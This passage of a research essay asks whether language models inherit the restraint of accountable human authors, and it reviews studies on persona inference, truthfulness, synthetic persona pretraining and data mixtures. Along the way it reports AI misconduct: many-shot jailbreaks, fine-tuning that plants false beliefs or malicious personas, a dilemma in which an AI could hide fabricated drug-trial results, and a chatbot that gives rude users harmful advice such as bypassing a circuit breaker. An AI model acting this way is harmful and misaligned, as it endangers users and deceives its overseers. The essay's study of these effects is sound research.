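All the figures so far assume that people wrote the web pages, but this is becoming less true. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest crawl contained text written or edited by a language model. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

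The researchers used pages from before 2022, when hardly any machine-written text existed, to estimate how often AI detectors wrongly flag human writing. They used known machine-written text to estimate how much the detectors miss.

In a Pew essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated a much higher figure for English-only pages, 33%. Both teams used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector.

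Part of the difference is that Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for errors. In tests, the detector caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human pages, then the true share would be

(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13

That is still far below 33%. The Pew team also seems to have set a stricter threshold. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while Visokay and colleagues' settings flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. A stricter threshold misses more machine-written text, which might explain much of the remaining gap. Until someone compares the two methods on the same pages, the true share for English could be from about a tenth to a third.

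The two studies agree much more closely on where this text appears. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order. This text was also more than twice as common on the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses, as on the most central ones. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets. Universities, governments and large newspapers still seem to publish mostly human writing.

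The share of AI-written text in a training set can differ from the share on the web. If a developer took half its pages from before 2022 and half from August 2026, about 12% would be AI-written, based on Visokay and colleagues' estimate. The share would be much higher if the developer used only recent pages, since Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release.

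Filters don't reliably remove this text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two of its crawls, and one of them turned up in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus. The page described something as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter correctly identified it as English, with a score of 0.985. One page among 443 million documents does no harm by itself, but it got through because the filters checked how the text looked and not whether it made sense. The DCLM filter may even favour machine-written pages, since it gives higher scores to text that resembles GPT-4's conversations, though this is a guess.

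Some developers add machine-written text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes experiments in which models rewrote web pages into formats such as tutorials. One setup produced more than 10 million documents. The original page may have had an accountable author, but that author never saw the new version and could hardly be blamed for a mistake in it.

Someone usually still answers for text that a model wrote on an ordinary website. A dog-walking business is just as easy to identify if a chatbot wrote its page about leash laws. An Ars Technica reporter lost his job over quotes that an AI tool had made up. Even suspected AI use can have consequences. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as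 AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

So premise 1 can still hold if the web is full of machine-written pages, as long as accountable people publish them. Premise 2 is harder to defend. If the dog walker reads and corrects the page before publishing it, the risk of losing customers has shaped the text. If he publishes it unread, nobody has considered the consequences of what it says, although he would still have to deal with them.

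Machine-written pages also pass on habits that models picked up earlier. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common online as in 2023. They note that journalists and academics use em dashes a lot and models use them even more. The same could happen with words like "allegedly". A future model would then learn the word partly from reporters who had to satisfy a lawyer, and partly from pages where an earlier model had added it without anyone checking the accusation.

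## How a model infers what kind of author is writing

After the word "allegedly", a newspaper story that a lawyer has read will probably continue differently from a chatbot's draft that nobody has read. Web pages rarely have labels showing how carefully someone wrote them, so a model predicts better if it can guess this from the wording. Premise 3, that a model reproduces the patterns in its training text, is therefore incomplete, because the text contains both careful and careless patterns, and which ones the model continues depends on what kind of author seems to be writing.

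### Adding up the possible authors

Suppose authors come in several types, and let z stand for the type that wrote a given text. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | context) = Σ p(z | context) × p(next | z, context)

where the sum runs over all the types. The first factor, p(z | context), is the probability that an author of type z wrote the text so far. The other factor is the probability that such an author would continue with a particular token. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use a version of this formula in which z covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals.

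The sum follows from the rules of probability, so a perfect predictor would give the same answers however it worked inside. Developers don't program the sum into a model, but training pushes the model toward those answers, because the average penalty, −log p, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Imagine a corpus in which accountable authors write 90% of the text. When they write about a suspected wrongdoer, they make a false accusation in 1% of cases, while unaccountable authors do so in 20%. If the context gives no clue about the author, a perfect predictor makes false accusations at the average rate:

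0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029

That is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the unaccountable tenth of the corpus.

Now suppose the text opens with an insult that is 20 times likelier to come from an unaccountable author. Multiplying each group's share by the relative likelihood of the insult gives 0.1 × 20 = 2 for unaccountable authors and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for accountable ones. The probability that the author is unaccountable is now 2 / 2.9, or about 0.69, and the rate of false accusations becomes

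0.31 × 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.20 ≈ 0.141

The rate has risen almost fivefold, to about 14%, although the model and its training are the same. Any restraint the model inherited depends on which author the context suggests. Cues other than an insult, such as a hint that nobody will check the text, might work in the same way.

False accusations are a cue that the author is unaccountable, because unaccountable authors make them at 20 times the rate of accountable ones. If the model happens to write one, it can continue the text as if an unaccountable author were writing, so the chance of another in the same text rises from 2.9% to 14%. After two, the chance is close to 20%.

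The table repeats the calculation for other corpora. Each cue is 20 times likelier to come from the kind of author it points to.

| Text by accountable authors | False accusations after a cue for an unaccountable author | With no cue | After a cue for an accountable author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 14.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

A model trained on the evenly split corpus makes fewer false accusations after a good cue (1.9%) than one trained on the 90% corpus makes with no cue (2.9%). The apparent author can therefore matter more than the share of careful text in the corpus. A larger share still helps, mainly by reducing the false accusations that follow bad cues. No cue in this example gets the rate below 1%, because the accountable authors make false accusations at that rate.

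Real authors don't divide into two types, and nothing in particular leads a model to sort them by accountability. The same company may write a list of risks and a brochure, but a model would predict both texts better by treating them as the work of different types of author. The model may then learn restraint as a feature of one genre, and not show it when the same company's name appears above a different kind of text.

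### An encyclopedia that contradicts itself

The formula describes a perfect predictor, but real models might use cruder methods. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that real models do infer what kind of author is writing, though only partially and unreliably.

Andreas's simplest evidence comes from a toy experiment in which he trained a small neural network on an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. Some authors believed the statements in set A, some believed those in set B, and some believed both sets, contradictions included. Nothing in the articles identified their authors. Yet partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to its average for authors who believed set A, the network wrote statements from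 set A 89% of the time.

Each article in the encyclopedia had a consistent view, even though the encyclopedia as a whole did not, and the network learned to keep to the view of the article it was processing. A model could learn care in a similar way, since a single court report follows a standard for making accusations even though the web as a whole has none.

Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked, with 92% accuracy, whether a review was favourable. Setting that unit by hand changed whether the network wrote praise or complaints. This is good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network something about an author's intentions, although whether a customer liked a product is about the easiest intention to detect.

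TruthfulQA is a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained nothing about the test questions, so they can't have supplied the answers. But the professor's prompt also included examples and a statement that he wanted to be truthful, so his title may have contributed little.

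The models dated from 2022 or earlier, and even Professor Smith was wrong 42% of the time. Andreas describes the findings as covering only small parts of what a full model of an author would need.

### A chatbot as one more character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit Andreas and several others with the underlying idea.

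A persona here means the traits, values and style that a model infers for a speaker and then follows when writing. The formal version of *the persona selection model* resembles the arithmetic above. After pretraining, the model has a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each answer that developers train the model to give is then evidence, which makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable and the others less probable.

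A model's inferences about the author explain some otherwise strange results. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. People who used those names mostly lived in the 19th century, so the training examples were evidence that the speaker lived then. Similarly, training examples that slip security flaws into code are evidence that the speaker is malicious, and in experiments, models trained on them have produced text expressing a wish to harm people.

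A model can also write as if it shared the inferred speaker's circumstances when it doesn't. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model that writes as if it had a body could presumably also write as if it had a job to lose. It would then be predicting what someone who faces sanctions would write, which would substitute for the missing sanction in premise 4. Borrowed accountability would then involve more than copied phrases, but it would depend on the character, and the substitute would disappear if the context suggested a speaker with nothing to lose.

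It is less clear how easily the context can change a model's character after later training. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, keep largely the same personality in any context. They compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, whereas the tuned models predicted their own replies very well and human ones much less well. This shows that tuned models write in a narrower range of voices than people do, but it is only indirect evidence that the context can't change their character.

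Marks and colleagues expect context to keep mattering. They cite "many-shot jailbreaks", in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model then complies with a request it would normally refuse.

Both sides could be right, because later training could make an unaccountable author improbable without ruling one out. Suppose it leaves only a 0.1% chance that the speaker is unaccountable, instead of 10%. If the other numbers from the earlier example stay the same, one cue of strength 20 would raise the rate of false accusations only from 1.0% to 1.4%, which would be hard to notice. Three independent cues of that strength would raise it to about 18%.

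The main weakness of the persona selection model is that it is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant varies between contexts, and that a language model sometimes drops out of character or plays the character badly. These concessions are sensible, but together they could make almost any behaviour fit the theory. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to judge whether a given behaviour supports the theory, and they leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains.

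### Truth, or the style of people who tell it

If truthful authors resemble one another, a model might learn to recognise them as a group. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model far behind current systems.

They first gave Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA and recorded its internal activity before it began to answer. A simple classifier then used that activity to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score was about 65%, which is better than chance but not by a huge margin. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 100%.) The signal grew stronger as Alpaca processed more of the question. The classifier also beat chance within five of the six largest categories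 of question, so topic alone doesn't explain the result.

Joshi and colleagues think the classifier was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it. A question phrased like a conspiracy forum post suggests that the answer will come from the same forum.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The test questions covered unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, didn't help with a question about climate. They trained another version on untruthful answers. As a control, they also trained Alpaca on ordinary trivia and search questions, in case practice at answering questions was enough to make it more truthful. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, as graded by another model on TruthfulQA and by the researchers on a separate set of common misconceptions.

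| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA | Separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 30.7 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24.4 | 45.3 |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8 | 49.2 |

Alpaca can't have learned the right answers on TruthfulQA from the training questions, so the training must have changed something more general. Practice at answering questions didn't have the same effect. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four-fifths, which suggests that the training brought out something Alpaca already had.

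On the other test set, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, while untruthful training lowered it by more than 23. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. Part of what Alpaca learned may have been to say no. At least in this experiment, making the model less truthful in general was much easier than making it more truthful.

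To find out where such a shared tendency could come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. They invented operators and gave each one a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 make 5, while authors who use the false meaning subtract and get 1. Each equation started with a label for its author.

In one version, each author was either right or wrong about nearly every operator. In another, every author was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors. The models then had to predict how an author would use an operator they had never seen that author use. When authors were consistent, a model correctly predicted that a so far truthful author would use the new operator truthfully and that an untruthful one would not. When each author was right about only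 some operators, the predictions showed no clear pattern. A model could even predict a false answer from the most truthful author, because the most similar author in training had been wrong about that operator.

So truthfulness spread to new cases only if truthful authors had something in common. This matters for premise 3 because accountable authors are not consistently truthful across topics. A legislator may be accurate about the budget and wrong about the last election, depending on what voters will punish. A model that learned from such authors might learn, topic by topic, which false claims each of them can make without being punished.

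The arithmetic models also computed both the true and the false answer. Classifiers could recover both from a model's internal activity, whichever author the equation belonged to. The inferred author seemed to determine which answer the model wrote. In the terms used earlier, the model had the knowledge in both cases, and its conduct depended on the persona. However, the models were small and the authors were labelled, and Joshi and colleagues left open whether large models work the same way.

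They also said they didn't know which features marked out a truthful author. The features could be superficial, such as a formal tone, in which case a well-written lie would pass as truthful. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to tell true from false without such features. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, with no difference in style. The models first memorised the facts. Then, much more slowly, they learned to separate true pairs from false ones, and became less confident about the second statement when the first was false.

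If ρ is the share of correct pairs, then knowing whether a pair is correct saves a model up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second fact. The saving is 1 bit if half the pairs are correct, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The reward for telling reliable authors from unreliable ones is therefore largest in a mixed corpus. Removing most of the unreliable text leaves less bad material to imitate, but it also gives a model less reason to learn the difference.

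Ravfogel and colleagues offer some evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In a set of labelled news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence about unreliable authors, because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that two arrests never took place would contain two "certain-false" mentions.

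In these experiments, "truth" also means the answer that appears most often in training. That definition works for the capital of France but not for a new accusation against a charity's treasurer, because the corpus contains no usual answer to compare it with. The model can judge the accusation only by who seems to have written it, and a confident, well-written accusation looks much the same whether or not anyone checked it.

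### Whether credible sources teach more

The inferred author affects what a model writes and might also affect what it learns. If training on a newspaper changed a model more than training on an anonymous post, accountable authors would have more influence than their share of the corpus alone would give them.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a small effect of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one standing for a reliable source and the other for an unreliable one. The model also trained on questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always agreed with the reliable source's definitions and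 never with the unreliable source's.

Next, the researchers trained the model on new definitions from both sources, this time without any questions. The model then answered questions more accurately about names that the reliable source had defined. It had learned during the earlier stage which string to rely on, and this affected how much it learned from later text. In a variant where the reliable source was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the source than on whether a definition fitted the other evidence. It had learned something like a reputation for the source, and kept relying on it despite occasional errors.

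The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only artificial data, and they were puzzled that, on one type of question, the model did better with definitions from a new source than with those from the reliable one.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes later experiments that fine-tuned models on thousands of realistic but invented documents asserting a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Some versions of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, some cited fictional ones, and some cited nobody. The models learned the false fact equally well from all three. They learned it somewhat less well when everyday language replaced technical language, though this change also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one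 another and stated the false fact directly.

This is evidence against the idea that accountable authors influence models more, but it isn't decisive. All the documents supported the same false claim, so no credible source contradicted a doubtful one. Credibility might matter more when sources disagree, as they do on the web.

Models seem to learn which sources have a good reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text associate news outlets with different levels of credibility, and that these levels correlate with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covers eight outlets, mostly in English, and the ratings are contested. A model could learn these reputations and still absorb a false claim from any document that repeats it often enough.

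### How early personas form

If pretraining supplies the characters, traces of them should be present before any later training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points during pretraining.

The researchers had each copy of the model write as a character with a certain trait, such as a man called Alex who means to cause harm, and then as a character with the opposite trait. They subtracted the average internal activity in the harmless case from the average in the harmful case to get a "persona vector". Adding this vector back while the model writes something else should make the text more harmful, and subtracting it should make the text less harmful. They did this for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

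Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil trait reached nearly its full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

The vectors kept changing during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Even so, early vectors could steer the finished chatbot. Results were broadly similar for another open model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil taken from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

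This fits the claim by Marks and colleagues that later training selects from characters that already exist. It also suggests that a developer who wants to change those characters should start with the pretraining text. But the study doesn't identify which text produced the vectors. Steering a model with a vector also doesn't prove that the model uses that vector to infer who wrote a page.

The four traits do not include carefulness. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, is the closest of the four to a habit that accountability produces. People in Tetlock's experiment did something similar when they knew the views of the person they would have to face.

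## Experiments that change whose text a model learns from

If a model inherits its conduct from the people who wrote its training text, changing those people should change the conduct. Researchers have tested this by mixing in anonymous posts, picking different posts from one website, and writing a new author into the corpus. The models' conduct did change, but text from people who faced no consequences for what they wrote didn't always make the finished model worse.

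### Adding an anonymous forum

4chan is an online forum where people post anonymously under very few rules. For its users, q and L in the earlier rule about risky sentences are both close to zero. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Olmo-1B models from scratch on mixtures of 4chan posts and C4, a cleaned-up selection of Common Crawl pages. Every model got the same amount of C4, but the share of 4chan posts rose in steps from 0% to 25% across the mixtures. The researchers trained two models on each mixture, starting from different random numbers.

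As the 4chan share rose from 0% to 20%, the models wrote more toxic text, as premise 3 predicts. But the toxicity ranking reversed when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity by pushing their internal activity along directions that separate toxic from harmless text. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

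| Training text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 plus 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering. The gap was smaller on a second set of prompts, but the model trained on 4chan text was still less toxic at every steering strength. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher proportions, though it stayed below the clean model's.

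Judging by the losses that Li and colleagues report, strong steering lowered the probability that the mixed model typically gave to the correct next token from about 7% to 4%. Weak steering hardly lowered it, so the weak column is probably more useful in practice.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more things than it has room for, so the directions that stand for different things overlap. They measure the overlap of a feature i as

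E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|

where v(i) is the feature's direction, with length 1, and the maximum runs over all the other features j. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units along the medical direction, and its answers about medicine suffer. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push does much less damage.

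In a tiny artificial network, a rare feature overlapped less with the others when the researchers added more examples of it. The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. Simple classifiers detected toxic text from the 25% model's internal activity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, than from the clean model's.

This suggests that more accountable text isn't always better. The 4chan posts worsened the model's default conduct, but they also improved its knowledge of a norm and made its conduct easier to correct. A developer who removed every unaccountable author might get a base model that is politer but represents rudeness less clearly. Ravfogel and colleagues' formula is consistent with this, since a model gains most from distinguishing reliable authors from unreliable ones when the corpus contains plenty of both.

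How much the 4chan posts help depends on the training that follows. Including 10% 4chan posts lowered toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5 when the model was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

Toxicity is also unusually easy to label. A developer who wanted to steer a model away from unchecked accusations would first need examples of them, which are hard to spot.

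### Two 4chan models and a strange benchmark

The best-known model of this kind is GPT-4chan, from 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, made it by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board (Mellor 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). The model wrote a lot of hate speech, but Kilcher claimed in its description that it did significantly better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA (ykilcher, *GPT-4chan*). If training on posts by anonymous people who faced no consequences for what they wrote had made a model more truthful, premise 3 would be in doubt.

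A 2026 model trained on the same collection of posts had the opposite result. According to frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* page, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 56.33 on TruthfulQA before continued pretraining on more than 2 million threads and 48.54 afterward.

Neither result settles much, partly because a model can improve its TruthfulQA score by forgetting things. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the benchmark's 817 questions to catch common misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions best.

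That may be what happened to GPT-4chan. The online magazine The Gradient pointed out that GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all scored below chance on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning may have erased some misconceptions and left the model guessing more randomly, in which case training GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more. GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, but TruthfulQA counts an irrelevant answer as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

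Yotsuba's drop is harder to dismiss, and frzr-labs attribute it to conspiracy theories and satire. But the model lost even more on one maths benchmark (8.52 points) and a few points on most other tests, so part of the drop may be general damage. Many of the threads discuss images that the model couldn't see, which probably also hurt its scores. The multiple-choice format is also a weak measure, since *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions.

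Even a perfect version of the benchmark would be an odd test of accountability, because careful and careless authors often share the misconceptions it covers. For example, a newspaper can repeat the myth that sugar makes children hyperactive without being sued, so its lawyers have no reason to remove the claim.

### Popular posts and ignored ones

Both 4chan models also lack a control, meaning a copy that got the same amount of extra training on other text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, included a control when they continued the pretraining of four existing chat models on Twitter posts. One copy of each model got "junk", which they defined as posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The other got posts of over 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and all the models then got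 the same brief instruction tuning.

The junk did more damage than the control posts. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% on a set of school science questions after training on junk and 72.1% after training on the control posts. Its risk score on harmful requests rose from 61.4 without either to 88.8 after junk and 68 after the control posts. Much of the decline in science came from the model answering without first reasoning through the question. Instruction tuning with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk still left the model 17 points short of its original science score.

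The control is valuable because further training on tweets changes a model whatever the tweets are like. Llama 3's psychopathy score on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the long, ignored posts. Without the control, readers might have attributed the whole increase to junk, even though about half of it also occurred without junk.

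It is unclear which group of authors was more accountable. Someone whose posts get 500 reactions probably has followers, and so a reputation to protect, while someone whose posts are ignored may have no audience to lose. Xing and colleagues may have made the model worse by training it on posts by the people with more at stake. The state legislators who repeated false claims of election fraud would be a similar case, because their audience also rewarded something other than accuracy.

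But length explains much of the result. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, junk raised the risk score by 28.6 points relative to the control, compared with 6.4 points when they selected by popularity alone. For the science questions, popularity mattered more than length (16.6 points against 10.0). So the increase in compliance with harmful requests seems to come mostly from short posts, which accountable people also write.

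### One speaker from the start

Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models learned truthfulness as a general trait only when truthful authors were consistent. Real authors often aren't, so Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added a consistent author to the corpus. They inserted a short comment into roughly a tenth of about 500 million documents. By token count, half of the commented text was harmful and half was a random sample of harmless pages.

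A language model wrote the comments in the first person, following a list of values that the researchers call a constitution. Each comment reacted to the text before it and cited the articles of the constitution that seemed relevant. A special marker preceded each comment and later introduced the chatbot's answers. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

The researchers trained several models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. One got the comments from the start, and another got them only in the last stage of pretraining. Two others got no comments, and one of those also learned nothing from the harmful documents. Later training was identical for all of them and used example answers in the same voice as the comments.

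One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI system discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results and must either report this or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The model with comments from the start chose the risky option, such as hiding the results, about 18 percentage points less often than the model with no comments. Neither the model that got its comments late nor the model that skipped the harmful documents showed such an improvement.

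The advantage of starting early rather than late grew with model size. On the dilemmas, it was about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters, which were trained on a fifth as much text, and 19 points in the larger models. For resisting jailbreaks, comments in the last stage were enough.

Using the same voice in later training also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on ordinary answers instead, it showed little of the benefit on the dilemmas. They call the link between the two voices "persona binding". In another test, they removed every example that cited a certain article of the constitution from the later training. On average over five articles, the model with early comments still cited the missing article about 21% as often as it otherwise would, while the model without comments never cited it. The model with comments must have learned the article in pretraining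 and carried that knowledge over to the chatbot.

This is probably the best evidence so far that adding one consistent author can change a model's values. That author is a language model, which nobody can sue or fire, so an author doesn't need to be accountable to produce text that teaches norms. Its comments also have an advantage over most human writing because they state the norm outright.

The result also supports the earlier point that "most" in premise 1 matters less than it seems. A speaker whose text made up about one token in 180 had a visible effect, presumably because it was consistent and later training steered the chatbot toward resembling it. Accountable authors wrote far more of the corpus, but they disagree with one another, and nothing marks them as the people the chatbot should resemble.

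Caution is warranted because the researchers measured which of the given options the model assigned a higher probability. The model never had to act on its choice or even write it out, so the test is only slightly closer to conduct than reciting a rule would be. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones.

In a side experiment with the smaller models, Minder and colleagues rewrote the comments in the third person. On a test of how well the models followed the constitution, those trained on the rewritten comments scored close to those trained with no comments. Writing the comments in the first person therefore seems to have helped.

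### Authors and the people they describe

*Story Imprinting* (2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion, because its models learned from characters in stories rather than from people speaking for themselves. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a finished OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 machine-written stories in which one person asks another for advice. All the characters are human. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

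The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 in ordinary conversations about other subjects. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a simulated user became rude partway through, and in none with polite users. A copy trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In one example, a user asks about a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The model first gives safe advice, but after the user insults it, it recommends bypassing the breaker.

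The same model wrote the harmful and harmless stories in much the same way, so authorship can't explain the difference. The stories differed in how a character behaved.

A second experiment, with Kimi-K2.6, used a subtler trait. The advisers in these stories always give good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language, such as fingers that pause over the keys, hints at how they feel about the work. The model adopted the preference that the stories implied. It chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after stories about advisers who seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories about advisers who seemed to dislike spreadsheets.

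Some characters influenced the chatbot more than others. The researchers gave helpful advisers one harmless quirk, such as bringing up bees when someone told them not to do something, and gave dismissive advisers another, such as bringing up crows. They also swapped the quirks, in case bees were easier to learn. The chatbot showed the helpful advisers' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive advisers' in about 10%. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. It had learned both quirks and used the one that belonged to the character it resembled at the time.

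This means the accountability argument may be incomplete if it covers only authors. An anonymous novelist with nothing to lose can write about a scrupulous accountant, and a model might learn scruples from that character. The z in the mixture formula would have to cover the people in a text as well as its author.

It also weakens the comforting point that people who disapprove of wrongdoing write most of the text about it. A reporter's story about a charity treasurer who took $40,000 contains the treasurer's behavior as well as the reporter's disapproval. By the logic of the bees and crows, a courteous, knowledgeable treasurer would be a worse influence than an obvious thug, because he is more like the chatbot. The sabotage experiment didn't include a narrator who condemned the saboteur, so nobody knows how much condemnation would help.

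The stories may have less influence in real training. When the researchers mixed them with text resembling ordinary pretraining data, the quirks spread much less to a base model. The 100 harmful stories were also extremely similar to one another, while newspapers describe treasurers behaving in many different ways.

The findings from the stories may not actually conflict with those from Minder and colleagues' third-person comments. The comments evaluated a document, while the stories showed a helpful person whom the chatbot could come to resemble. The comments were also used in pretraining, long before the model became a chatbot, while the stories were used to train a finished chatbot. No experiment has compared the two directly.

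### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates accountability. 4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in topic, slang, rudeness and quality as well as anonymity. Xing and colleagues varied the length and popularity of posts from the same website. The two 2026 studies control their texts much better, but machines wrote the parts that mattered, so no author had anything to lose in any version.

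An easy first step would be to change only the byline, giving identical articles either a named reporter with an employer or a throwaway username. *Story Imprinting* used a similar method in one experiment, leaving a blank for the name of an adviser's university and filling it in only after the story was written, so the stories were otherwise the same. The chatbot picked up the quirks of advisers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations, and those of advisers from other universities in 21.7%.

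The result is hard to predict, because the university names had a clear effect, but in the earlier experiments with invented documents, models learned a false fact no better from credible sources than from anonymous ones. Whatever the result, swapping bylines on identical articles would test only the effect of the label, not whether accountability improves the writing.

To test whether accountability itself matters, researchers would have to get the same people to write about the same things with different amounts at stake. They could hire freelance reporters and give them files on invented charities, some with a treasurer who steals and some with one who only looks guilty. They would then randomly assign each article to one of the first three conditions.

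| Version | What the writer can lose |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because the article is anonymous |
| B | Part of the fee and some reputation, if a fact-checker finds an error |
| C | Part of the fee and some reputation, if the charity complains |
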